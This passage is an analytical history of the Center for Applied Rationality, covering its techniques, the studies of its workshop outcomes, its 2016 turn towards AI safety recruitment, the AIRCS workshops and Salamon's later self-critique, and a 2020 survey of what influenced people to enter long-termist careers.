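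The classes dealt with plans, habits and disagreements more than with AI. CFAR's handbook for participants (2021) begins each class with a note on where the technique came from and how confident the staff are in it.

**The inner simulator** is CFAR's name for the part of the mind that predicts events without deliberate reasoning. People use it when they catch a falling pen, or tell from the way a friend walks into the room that she is upset. The handbook chapter *Murphyjitsu* uses it to test plans, because people asked to imagine the worst still tend to be too optimistic. In one experiment, 37 psychology students estimated how long their theses would take if everything went as badly as possible. Their estimates averaged 48.6 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5.

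Suppose someone wants to start running before work. The procedure goes like this:

1. She writes a plan concrete enough to picture: a run at seven on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, starting next week.
2. She imagines that three months have passed and she has given up, and notices how surprised she feels. She isn't surprised at all.
3. She asks herself what happened. The answer that comes to mind is that it rained one Wednesday, she couldn't find her jacket, and she went back to bed.
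4. She changes the plan to prevent that. She will hang the jacket by the door and arrange to run with a neighbour.
5. She imagines failing again, and keeps patching the plan until failure would really shock her.

Some research supports step 3. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that people think of more ways an event could come about if they imagine it has already happened. The chapter reports many favourable anecdotes for the whole procedure but no formal research.

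The inner simulator also learns only from experience, yet it produces confident answers about situations a person has never experienced. Many drivers brake hard the first time they skid on ice, because braking has always stopped the car before. The chapter adds that the simulator is terrible with large numbers, citing the drowning birds as an example. Both weaknesses matter for AI risk. Nobody has lived alongside a machine more capable than people, so a feeling that the catastrophe "wouldn't really happen", or that it obviously would, is weak evidence.

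**Goal factoring** is a way to stop treating a choice as all or nothing. In *Goal Factoring*, a lesson from the thirty-part online series Hammertime, the reader first picks an action and writes down every goal it serves and everything unpleasant about it, then looks for other ways to reach each goal.

CFAR's own chapter, also called *Goal Factoring*, opens with a tired person on a Friday night. A friend wants him at a party, but he has good leftovers and a film he has been meaning to watch. Most people would just choose between going and staying in. If he lists what he wants, he may find that he cares about the friend's feelings and about catching up with her, but hardly at all about the party. He could then stay in, tell her why and invite her to breakfast. CFAR's staff developed this technique by trial and error rather than from psychological research, and the chapter describes the support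 for it as anecdotal.

**Double crux** is a technique for handling disagreements. CFAR's Duncan Sabien introduced it at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, and said his colleagues had invented it after asking why some arguments go so much better than others. A crux is a belief that a person's opinion depends on, so if she changed her mind about the belief, she would change her opinion too. The two people each look for their own cruxes and then for one they share but disagree about. They then try to settle that point instead of the original argument.

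For example, a woman wants to get a dog and her flatmate doesn't. He first objects to hair on the furniture. When pressed, he admits that he could live with the hair, but he expects to end up doing all the walks. She says that she wouldn't want a dog either if she believed she would skip the walks. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether she will walk the dog every morning, and they can test that by having her walk a neighbour's dog for a month.

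The method depends on finding something both people can check, which is hard for AI risk because a shared crux may be a prediction about a machine that doesn't exist yet. People can also have many weak reasons for an opinion and no single crux. Still, looking for one makes each person find out what the other thinks. John Salvatier, who works on CFAR's current programme, has criticised the long debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson because, in his view, each man used the other as a foil for explaining his own position, and neither spent long just trying to understand.

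### Summer programmes for school students

CFAR also taught high school students with unusual mathematical talent at a free camp, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC). The camp first met for a week in Berkeley in August 2012 and ran every summer through 2019. In the discussion under a 2013 fundraising appeal, a CFAR staff member called the camp "particularly key" because its students might influence future technology.

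A European Summer Program on Rationality followed. In 2019 CFAR handed it to a separate organisation run by Jan Kulveit. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder with ties to effective altruism, gave about $1.2 million for the two programmes and related work between 2016 and 2018.

### The randomized trial of 2012

In its first summer, CFAR began the kind of experiment Yudkowsky had called for. For some of the people who wanted to come, it decided at random who could attend and who could not. It surveyed both groups before the workshops and about a year later, and also surveyed their friends about them.

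Random selection is valuable because it makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the workshop. If both groups became happier over the year, the workshop was probably not the reason. But the trial had only about 50 participants and a long list of questions. When researchers test many outcomes, some will seem to improve by luck. With twenty outcomes, no real effects and the usual 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%:

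$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

This assumes that the outcomes are independent of each other, which survey answers seldom are, but the problem is a real one.

*2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015), by a research associate at CFAR, reported the main results. Workshop participants improved on short measures of general self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to solve problems) and emotional stability. Both results passed a stricter 1% significance threshold. Keys still thought they needed repeating, because a small study with many outcomes produces false positives and exaggerates the effects it finds.

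The trial found no clear effect on income, happiness or exercise. One reader of CFAR's December 2013 appeal was disappointed that the organisation had mentioned these results without really responding to them. A staff member replied that they had expected mostly negative results from so small a trial, and had run it to find out which ideas to test more carefully later. That is a sensible use of a pilot study if a bigger trial follows.

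One part of the trial tried to measure more directly what Yudkowsky had wanted to improve, which was how well people form their beliefs. Interviewers talked to applicants about intellectual topics, and CFAR scored the conversations. The scores were unreliable and scoring took a lot of work, so CFAR never repeated the interviews after the workshops. CFAR was also slow to write up the whole trial. In 2015 a member of the control group complained that he had never seen the results, and CFAR agreed that it should have posted them.

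### The study of 2015

CFAR dropped the control group for its next study. Keys explained that a randomized design would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year, which was expensive. He could survey far more people by comparing participants with their earlier selves.

Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people completed a survey about a week before their workshop. On average about a year later, 135 of them (69%) completed a second one. Keys reported each change as an effect size, written *d*:

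$$d = \frac{\text{average after} - \text{average before}}{\text{standard deviation before}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely scores were spread before the workshop. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. An effect of 0.36 means that the average participant a year later would have scored higher than about 64% of participants did beforehand. The table gives half of the study's 24 measures.

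| Measure | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Good approach to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Feeling less stuck in life | 0.31 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
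| Satisfaction with friendships | 0.11 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Openness to experience | 0.01 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount, more than luck is likely to explain, since chance alone would have produced only about one significant result. Participants reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. They were also more satisfied with their romantic lives, mostly because more of them were in a relationship (67%, up from 58%).

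The rise in happiness does not contradict the 2012 trial, which was much too small to detect an effect of 0.19. The rise was also measured without a control group, so it may have had causes other than the workshop.

### What happened to people's reasoning

The survey tested for four errors of judgement, and participants did not improve significantly on any of them. Three of the tests could not have shown an improvement, because Keys found no significant sign of those errors in the participants even before the workshop. These three tests covered calibration (whether people are right as often as they expect to be), anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it) and framing (changing an answer when only the form of the question changes).

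The remaining test was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married. If she is, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

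To keep people from remembering the puzzle, Keys gave it to half of them before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. Of those tested before, 34% solved it, compared with 43% of those tested after. That may be a real improvement, but with about 120 answers in all, the study could not distinguish it from chance. It would have needed roughly 450 people in each half to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that size.

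Participants were fairly good at the puzzle to begin with. In the study Keys took it from, 14% of people solved it, while 46% of Less Wrong users did in a 2012 survey. A course that attracts people who already reason well has less room to improve them, and its results may be weak evidence of how the same lessons would affect the general public.

Keys wrote that the study did not focus on participants' epistemics, meaning how accurately they form beliefs. He had mostly used scales that psychologists had already tested, which measured well-being and personality better than epistemics. CFAR's largest study therefore showed that its alumni felt better about their work, but it did not show whether they had become better at judging arguments, such as the argument about AI risk.

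### Four possible explanations other than the workshop

Keys discussed four reasons why the improvements might be misleading, and he could answer some of them much better than others.

Participants rated themselves, so they might have chosen whichever answers sounded best. Keys pointed out that scores on the happiness scale agree with what people's friends say about them. The same people took both surveys, so any habit of giving flattering answers should largely cancel out, unless the workshop changed which answers seemed flattering. CFAR taught people to plan for obstacles and to treat their emotions as useful, and the two biggest effects in the study were on questions about projects and emotions. Keys advised readers to put less weight on those results. He was still collecting surveys from participants' friends, which would be a better check.

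Keys had stronger evidence about the people who never completed the second survey. If all 61 of them had stayed the same, every effect would shrink to 69% of its reported size, and the effect on happiness would fall from 0.19 to 0.13. Keys thought this was probably too pessimistic and checked it in two ways. He first used late responders to estimate the missing answers, since people who need several reminders presumably resemble those who never reply. His combined measure of improvement fell only from 0.54 to 0.51. He also followed up with nonrespondents from the two latest workshops until 42 of 48 participants had replied. The average improvement for those workshops was again 0.54, so missing replies probably did not distort the results much.

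It is harder to tell how participants would have changed without a workshop. Happiness and emotional stability do not usually rise during people's twenties, and conscientiousness rises by only about 0.03 a year, compared with the 0.24 that Keys found. The time between the two surveys also varied from about six months to a year and a half, and people with a longer gap had not improved more, which is evidence against slow, steady growth. It doesn't rule out a burst of change in the first few months, as one might expect from people who have just decided to improve their lives. Such people may sign up for a workshop and also look for a new job or start therapy.

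A related problem is **regression to the mean**, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards normal. If people sign up when life is going badly, most of them will feel better a year later whatever they do. Many participants had booked months ahead, which gave them some time to recover before the first survey. Keys had very little other evidence, so he asked CFAR's staff whether people tended to arrive at a high point or a low one, without telling them why he wanted to know. Five replied, giving scores of +3, −4, +3, −2 and +2 on a scale from −10 (low) to +10 (high). The average was close to zero, but the staff disagreed with each other, and all five stressed that they were guessing.

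A comparison group would have helped with the last two problems, even without random selection. One reader suggested surveying people whom CFAR had accepted but who could not come because of their schedules. CFAR had considered a looser comparison group of Less Wrong readers or newsletter subscribers, but decided against it for this study.

The study is decent evidence that people who went to a workshop were, by their own account, doing somewhat better a year later, but weaker evidence that the workshop was the cause.

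### Whether CFAR was ever for the general public

Many of CFAR's supporters believed it was trying to raise the sanity waterline. A donor who gave $100 in 2015 added the message "Let's raise that sanity waterline!" In August 2025, Salamon wrote on Less Wrong that raising the waterline had never been much of CFAR's mission, and several readers objected.

The critics had good evidence. The post that first announced the plan for a rationality organisation discussed materials for local meetups, high schools and colleges. On its early website, CFAR described a community of tens of thousands of people and told donors they would be helping society's economic and political future. In its 2013 appeal, it promised free and cheap teaching materials with a "far broader reach" than the workshops. By then, CFAR had helped develop a course on rational thinking at the University of California, Berkeley,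 with the Nobel laureate Saul Perlmutter, and was trying out three-hour and one-day classes.

Salamon then corrected part of her account. She said the founders had at first hoped to reach hundreds of thousands or millions of people through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky had tried to write a lesson on sunk costs (the mistake of continuing with something only because one has already paid for it) that a group could learn from even if the person reading it aloud didn't understand the subject well. But by the 2012 minicamps, the plan was mostly to teach people who were easy to teach because they were willing to pay and practise. She preferred this partly because it made CFAR answerable to its students, and partly because she had few good ideas for reaching anyone else. She was still content to say that CFAR had tried to raise the sanity of "smart rationality hobbyists".

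She also said the founders had wanted different things. Galef probably cared more than the others about the wider public, and left after a few years. A colleague who worked at CFAR from 2017 to 2021 remembered repeated attempts to agree on an aim, most of which failed. Salamon called CFAR's public statements "deceptive, in a fairly common but nevertheless bad way", because CFAR had used them to encourage everyone's hopes instead of saying which ones came first. The colleague disagreed, and said he had tried unusually hard to be honest when he spoke for the organisation.

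Both sides can find support in the 2013 appeal. In it, CFAR gave its long-term goal as creating people who "can and will solve important problems", which sounds like a plan for a select group, but then asked for money to reach many more. CFAR's work fits Salamon's description better. It had 1,900 guests in eight years, or roughly 240 a year, and a $3,900 course that takes about 30 people at a time cannot change how a country thinks.

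According to Salamon, a large majority of donations to CFAR between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI risk, many of whom gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI. CFAR did not declare AI safety its focus until December 2016. Salamon now thinks it was a problem to take that money while teaching hobbyists who had not necessarily come because of AI.

### CFAR in 2025 and 2026

The pandemic stopped the workshops in 2020, and CFAR was mostly inactive for about five years. Salamon had doubts about CFAR's earlier work, and in *Comment reply* she gave her explanation of why it had achieved less than she hoped. CFAR tried out a small workshop in June 2025. Its November workshop was the first full public one since 2022, according to its website. Another followed near Austin, Texas, in January 2026, and CFAR (2026) announced a third for September 30 to October 4 in the San Francisco Bay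 Area.

The format is much the same, with about 25 participants for four and a half days. Roughly two thirds of the classes are old, including the inner simulator and goal factoring. In a popular new session, participants take turns as "hero" and "sidekick". The hero works on any problem for ten minutes, and the sidekick helps as directed. CFAR now charges between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, and employs its instructors part-time. It advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to come, because there is some evidence that intensive retreats, including its own, can trigger episodes.

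CFAR's workshops no longer aim to recruit people to work on AI. CFAR describes the new ones as a small convention for people whose hobby is rationality, which is very different from educating the public. Salamon wrote that the old workshops had too often tried to do something "to" their guests, and that she would rather close CFAR than do that again.

Some former colleagues are not reassured. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR until 2019 and wrote its handbook, publicly advised people to stay away. He said certain staff members had not reliably put participants' interests first, and he didn't trust them with people in a vulnerable state. He also thought at least 95% of participants had not had this problem. He gave few details, so the warning is hard for an outsider to assess. Salamon acknowledged it in her appeal for donations and said most of the people she had heard from were glad to see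 the workshops return.

CFAR missed its fundraising target that winter but carried on with its plans. It acknowledged in its appeal that randomized trials had not confirmed most of what it teaches. When Salamon announced the new workshops, she asked readers what data she should collect to find out how participants were doing and how CFAR was affecting them.

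## The workshops for future AI safety researchers

CFAR's public workshops drew people who wanted to think better or get more done, whatever their goals. From 2015, CFAR also ran free programmes for mathematicians, programmers and AI students who might go on to do AI safety research. These programmes reused many of the same classes, but CFAR now cared a good deal about what the participants did afterwards.

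### Summer fellows and AI students

The first of these programmes was the MIRI Summer Fellows programme, a three-week course that CFAR ran for MIRI in July 2015. It aimed to make people better at technical research on **AI alignment**, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what their users want, even when the systems are much more capable than the users. CFAR's staff organised it at short notice and would have cancelled it if they had not found 14 good participants. They said they could not have planned it a year earlier, because AI risk had only recently become a respectable topic. So mathematicians had become easier to interest in AI risk within a year, probably not because their reasoning had improved.

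The programme ran every summer until 2019. The 2016 course lasted two weeks and focused on helping new researchers contribute to MIRI's technical agenda, according to MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016). *AI Summer Fellows Program* advertised a later course with places for 20 to 24 people. By the fifth summer, according to *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, participants got an overview of CFAR's classes, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research alongside MIRI staff.

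CFAR also wanted to reach AI students who had no connection with MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, recommended a grant of $111,757 for this work. CFAR argued in the project summary in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) that even very intelligent people have biases that are especially likely to distort their judgement about AI alignment, and that leaders in the field had found it crucial to practise overcoming them. But those leaders were judging their own progress, and CFAR's 2015 survey had found little sign of most of the biases it tested for.

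CFAR planned to teach 45 of the most promising AI students and stay in touch with them. According to a staff member's comment on *AIRCS Workshop*, a later participant's account, the grant paid for one experiment, "CFAR for ML" (machine learning), in September 2016. It gave about 23 people most of an ordinary workshop, followed by an extra day of discussion about AI alignment.

### The change of mission in 2016

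On December 3, 2016, CFAR announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that it would concentrate on people working to reduce existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The groups it named were AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking works.

CFAR ran the workshops because it thought AI safety lacked good thinking more than it lacked supporters. Someone who has picked up the conclusion without the argument behind it can repeat it but can't do much to improve the research. CFAR therefore wanted to help a small number of people reason well together, an approach it called "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting".

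The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. If a forecaster gives event *i* a probability of *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over *N* events is:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better: a forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who gives it 30% scores 0.49. A reader pointed out that boosting one's Brier score therefore means getting worse. He also noticed that the score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave 1% to an event that happened from one who gave it one in a million (0.98 against 1.00), which is a serious flaw for anyone estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

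The slogan was clumsy, but the distinction behind it was the one CFAR most needed to get right. A teacher who wants students to reason well has to accept it when they reach a different conclusion, whereas a recruiter loses a recruit when that happens.

Salamon tried to reassure people nine days later, in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She promised that CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if it might pull them towards what the staff thought was the wrong answer. It would also introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion and avoid any method that would work less well if students knew how it worked. But CFAR was too small to serve every cause equally. She also admitted to having "goofed" with two colleagues, one of them Julia Galef, who had joined in 2012 to build an organisation neutral between causes.

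The public workshops continued. CFAR valued having a wider community of people interested in rationality, and it still depended on the fees.

### Donors and alumni object

Some people who agreed about AI still objected, because they thought a neutral CFAR would attract a wider range of participants, including some who would avoid anything with AI in its name. One person who had enjoyed a workshop that May said they had been willing to come partly because CFAR was, or at least seemed, separate from MIRI.

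The most thorough critic was a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps. He expected CFAR's staff to face "an enormous temptation" to discover and teach only the methods of reasoning that made AI risk look like the top priority. He thought they would also have trouble noticing if they did this. Anyone can check the temperature to track global warming, but AI risk has no similar measure, and experts whom CFAR had trained might be reluctant to tell it that it was failing. He had no objection to special seminars for AI researchers, but he did not want them to be the point of the organisation.

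He was also disappointed with the results. In 2011 he had looked forward to rationalist tycoons, Olympians, mayors and DJs, but five years later he saw some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party and a couple of research institutes whose success nobody could measure.

Others replied that he was leaving out a lot. CFAR had helped start-ups and the effective altruism movement, and leaders of the Future of Life Institute had attended its workshops before the institute secured a $10 million pledge from Elon Musk for AI safety research. Another reader argued that members of a group can make better plans when each knows that all the others are committed to AI safety. These are good reasons to think that CFAR was useful to the AI safety movement, but they don't address the lawyer's worry about what would happen to the teaching. The argument about shared commitment may strengthen that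 worry, since a group whose members all know they agree has fewer people to spot a bad argument.

Two readers argued about whether AI researchers needed the training. One thought these researchers might dismiss the danger to avoid admitting that their own work was harmful. The other answered that safety researchers had a motive to believe in the danger, because without it they would be working on a problem that did not exist. Both suspicions are reasonable, and a course that teaches only the first is persuading students rather than teaching them to reason.

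Several people suggested keeping CFAR neutral and starting a separate organisation for AI. One donor who stopped giving because of the change offered to fund a new neutral institute more generously than he had funded CFAR.

### Four days in Bodega Bay

The new focus led to workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which CFAR and MIRI ran together from February 2018 until the pandemic. They held eight or nine a year, with about 15 participants each, in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* offered free places and free travel from anywhere in the world. The organisers recruited mostly from groups whose style of thinking they liked, such as functional programmers, who write software in a way that resembles mathematics.

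*CFAR* (2019), the organisation's progress report, describes the purpose of the workshops as recruiting and training programmers for technical alignment research. About half of the material was on rationality, and the series took up roughly a third of CFAR's staff time. In a public question session that December, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), CFAR offered to explain why it did not want to become a recruiting agency.

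Arthur, a French researcher in logic, described his visit in *AIRCS Workshop*. He had found MIRI through the Harry Potter novel and then read Yudkowsky's essays, which was the path the teaching project was meant to open. He applied for an internship and told the interviewer that he wasn't convinced MIRI's work was important and that MIRI had a financial motive to be persuasive. MIRI invited him to a workshop before deciding on his application.

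That put him in an awkward position. The staff asked participants to practise CFAR's techniques on a real personal problem. His main problem was that he needed a job, and the person helping him might have a say in whether he got one. He also took part in "circling", a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling at that moment. Another participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and had come to talk about AI.

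Arthur accepted that a 2% chance of losing all life in the next century would justify the careers of a hundred researchers. He asked the staff why they thought the chance was that high. One said that AI was fewer than ten breakthroughs away from matching humans in general ability, and others pointed to the speed of progress. Arthur expected such breakthroughs to need decades of basic research, and he doubted that companies or universities would pay for it. After a class on double crux, he realised that much of the disagreement came from his being far more pessimistic than the staff about the future of research. A MIRI employee told him that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks.

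His pessimism about AI progress turned out to be wrong, but his mistake was about technology and funding. He had followed the arithmetic and applied the techniques, and he was still unconvinced.

MIRI turned Arthur down a few days later. Buck Shlegeris, who handled the application, replied that MIRI did so because Arthur lacked background in AI safety, and that Arthur had misinterpreted several things people said. Arthur accepted that his memory was imperfect. Salamon added that some people find out at a workshop that AI safety isn't for them, and that CFAR counted this as a good outcome.

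This is one man's account, and he wrote it after a rejection. He also said he enjoyed the event and that the staff took great care not to frighten anyone. Shlegeris gave a talk about how soon human-level AI might arrive and then asked the audience what was wrong with it, which suggests he was not simply trying to persuade them. Still, people who want a job from their teachers have a reason to agree with them.

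### Internal double crux on AI risk

One exercise from these workshops shows how teaching can unintentionally turn into persuasion. In double crux, two people look for a point that would change both their minds. Salamon developed **internal double crux**, in which one person takes both sides, for people whose arguments and gut feelings conflict, and led many participants through a 90-minute version called "internal double crux on AI risk".

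A programmer might find no mistake in the case for AI risk but still plan her career as if nothing of the kind will happen. In the exercise, she holds a conversation with herself about whether the risk is real. Speaking for the argument, she says that machines are improving quickly and nobody knows how to control a very capable one. Speaking for her gut, she answers that she can't picture any of this and isn't sure that "AI" refers to anything in particular. She goes back and forth, looking for what is true in each side, until she reaches a view she can fully accept. She might finish more worried or realise that the argument never made sense to her.

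Salamon based the technique partly on the way mathematicians read a textbook. They check a proof and accept that the theorem is true, but it doesn't yet feel obvious, so they question themselves until they can see why it has to be true. A mathematician with a sound proof knows that only the intuition needs to change. The comparison is weaker for AI risk because nobody has a proof, so the gut feeling may be right and the argument wrong.

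In *Comment reply* (June 2022), Salamon said she had made the exercise prominent at AIRCS and the summer programme largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. She guessed that it had often helped people use verbal reasoning to overpower their less verbal instincts, even when the reasoning was wrong. Her main example is a man she calls Bob, who had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After a session of internal double crux with her, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work and burned out again about a year later.

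Bob might have burned out again without the exercise, and his story is not about whether AI is dangerous. But his instincts about burnout came from experience, so they deserved more weight than anyone's instincts about advanced AI. Salamon said she had several similar stories about other people and topics, and concluded from them that the technique often helped people convince themselves of what they already had a motive to believe.

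Suppose, with invented numbers, that the exercise would leave 60% of people more worried if AI risk is real and 55% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 55, or about 1.09, so by Bayes' theorem someone who began with a 30% belief that the risk is real and came out more worried should move only to about 32%. A participant who feels that everything finally makes sense will probably move much further.

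One participant was puzzled by Salamon's criticism. He remembered CFAR teaching people to be open to either outcome, not to give the non-verbal side an insulting name, and to let it answer in its own way, often with an image of what would happen. The exercise had taught him to listen to his instincts more, and he would have been surprised if most people had learned the opposite. The instructions were fair as he heard them, and Salamon agrees that she meant them to be, but this doesn't show whether their effect was fair. CFAR could have tested that by asking people for a probability before the exercise, straight after it and a year later, and checking how many became less worried.

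### How Salamon explained the trouble

Salamon had started from the belief behind Yudkowsky's essays, that people struggled to take AI risk seriously because of gaps in their reasoning. She thought it crucial to win them over by improving their thinking in general, and she endorsed slogans such as "help people think, don't try to persuade people of anything".

She attributed the trouble to how CFAR decided which classes to keep. The staff kept a class if they found it convincing, if students liked it and if they approved of how students seemed to change. In the AI programmes, they could also see whether students considered careers in AI safety, admired the staff or seemed likely to defer to MIRI. They could observe all of this within days or months, but finding out whether a class had helped anyone do better research might take years. In two years of AIRCS, the staff had about eighteen chances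 to see how participants responded to a class, but many participants would not have finished a research project by then.

Under those conditions, a class that persuades people will tend to survive whether or not it helps them think, even if no one plans it that way. Checking whether a technique works on a hard practical problem is slow and often discouraging, and an instructor who skips the check has a popular new class ready for the next workshop. *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (Salamon, 2020) had already described a similar temptation for tutors, who can get better at prompting students to show signs of understanding instead of helping them understand.

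She had hoped that caring about human survival would keep CFAR honest, because people with so much at stake should want techniques that work. She now thinks it often made CFAR less honest. MIRI kept much of its research secret, so participants could not judge it directly, and she wanted them to be impressed by the staff's thinking instead. She avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks, and often kept quiet about opinions that might look foolish or that differed from MIRI's. She chose some classes partly to make the staff look competent. At the time, she told herself that she was giving people true evidence about MIRI's abilities.

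Her account has exceptions, since the programmes that supported MIRI's research did sometimes show whether a technique worked. Focusing, a method for finding words for a vague sense that something is off, gained a better reputation at CFAR because it had sometimes helped with actual research problems.

The lawyer had predicted much of this in 2016, when he warned that AI risk would distort CFAR's methods and that nobody would be able to measure the damage. Yudkowsky had described the general danger in his 2009 essays on schools that never test their techniques, but knowing about it was apparently not enough to prevent it.

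### Whether she was right

Salamon called her explanation "personal guesswork". She wrote it as a long reply to a comment, without consulting most of the people who had worked with her, and focused on her own mistakes because that was less awkward than discussing theirs. Her evidence about her own motives is about as good as anyone could have, though people can remember events as neater than they were. She has weaker evidence about what happened to the other instructors and the guests.

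CFAR's 2019 report on AIRCS independently supports her claim that the workshops' effect on recruitment was much easier to see than their effect on reasoning. The main result CFAR gave was a count of graduates who had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research. It wrote only that the workshops "seemed" to help people reason better about alignment.

A simpler explanation, that training can't fix most of what holds people back, would fit many of the same facts. The reader whose question prompted Salamon's post had included it among several possible reasons for CFAR's difficulties. She discussed some of his other suggestions but not that one. CFAR's 2015 study, which covered people at ordinary workshops before the change of mission, had found no clear improvement in reasoning either. Pressure to recruit for AI safety therefore can't be the whole explanation, although her point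 about keeping the classes that students liked would apply to those workshops too.

Some readers thought she was too hard on CFAR. One, who knew its European workshops, said it had "actually got quite far" and worried that people would remember her post as an explanation of how CFAR had failed. He admired the teaching and thought the staff had made a heroic effort to stay honest. Most people underestimate how long a project will take, which makes long projects look better than they are, but they also undervalue distant rewards, which makes those projects look worse. A teacher who corrects only the first error may therefore leave a student making worse decisions. He thought CFAR's mix of classes was balanced enough to avoid this problem and benefit most people.

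Salamon agreed that CFAR had achieved some real things. She said that some classes, including inner simulator, goal factoring and double crux, seemed to help people think, and that many guests became more reflective during the four days and often stayed so, to a lesser degree, for several months. Another reader had never attended because the workshops seemed "far too culty", but he had learned several techniques from the handbook and still used them, finding them useful but not life-changing.

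A former CFAR employee stressed how hard the task had been, because there may have been very few people with the right abilities and no one knew how to recognise them. She thought the training might also need ten years to show results. If so, it is too early to call the workshops a failure, but the staff would have had even less feedback to help them correct mistakes along the way.

There was less agreement about whether teaching and AI safety belonged together. One reader compared combining them to mixing oxygen and hydrogen. Salamon replied that, as long as the teachers avoided chasing influence, the two subjects could help each other because both involve working out what good thinking is. Another reader suggested developing the techniques first with people outside AI, where results come sooner, and only then offering them to AI researchers. CFAR had the students for such a test from its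 years of public workshops, but it had dropped its control group after 2012.

Hardly anyone questioned Salamon's starting belief. She said in the discussion that she had wanted Bayes' theorem in CFAR's early classes because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI, or would at least find it helpful. A reader replied that a short story about postage stamps had convinced him about fifteen years earlier, when he knew nothing about Bayes. In his experience, some quite dim people understood the argument at once, while many very clever ones could not say what was wrong with it but still didn't take it seriously. He thought the difference might be a natural resistance to peer pressure, and suggested that CFAR look for people who already had it instead of trying to produce them.

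## How many people these projects brought into AI safety work

According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. Yudkowsky had wanted to find such people through his teaching since at least 2003. The best evidence on whether this worked comes from two surveys by Open Philanthropy, which had funded CFAR's summer camps.

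### Who took the 2020 survey

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about 200 people what had led them to work, or consider working, on problems that affect the long-term future. Many worked on AI risk or planned to, while others worked on preventing pandemics or building the effective altruism movement.

Open Philanthropy asked advisers in each field to suggest people whose careers looked unusually valuable, and nobody could volunteer for the survey. As a rough guide, an adviser was to suggest someone if they would give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop that person from being magically barred from the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 completed the questionnaire, which took about three hours and paid $200.

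Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reported in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021) that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

That sample suits the teaching project's narrower aim of finding a few exceptional people. But the advisers belonged to the same small community as the organisations they were helping to assess, and some worked for those organisations. Probably nobody would have listed a programmer who read the essays in 2008 and then went quietly to work in a university department.

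### How Open Philanthropy scored influence

Respondents first listed, without any suggestions, whatever had most increased the good they expected to do in the world. They then picked the four most important things, which could include a supportive family or a naturally open mind as well as books and workshops.

Respondents then marked how much each of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" for CFAR added the average of the two scores, (−1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1 point, to its total.

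Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a private weight, its guess at how much good that person's career would do. If person *i* has weight *w* and gives influence *j* a score of *p*, the influence's share of all the credit is:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_i w_i\, p_{ik}}$$

Under this formula, one person with a weight of 100 counts as much as ten people with a weight of 10 each. Open Philanthropy stressed that the weights were guesses, and that people who had been in the field longer tended to get higher weights.

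### What the respondents credited

Rose put Yudkowsky's writings in the top group of influences, which scored highly however he measured them. The other members were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, the writings of Peter Singer, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the works of its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known book is *Superintelligence*.

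CFAR, Less Wrong and the AI company OpenAI were in a second group. They matched the leaders on some measures and fell well behind on others. Less Wrong's score excluded Yudkowsky's writing, which had a separate entry. MIRI was in neither group, although Open Philanthropy gave it half the credit whenever someone named a workshop it had run with CFAR.

An influence could rank high with few votes. When Open Philanthropy counted how often respondents listed each influence among their top four, CFAR came fourth, though fewer than 16 of the 217 had listed it. No influence received more than 10% of the points.

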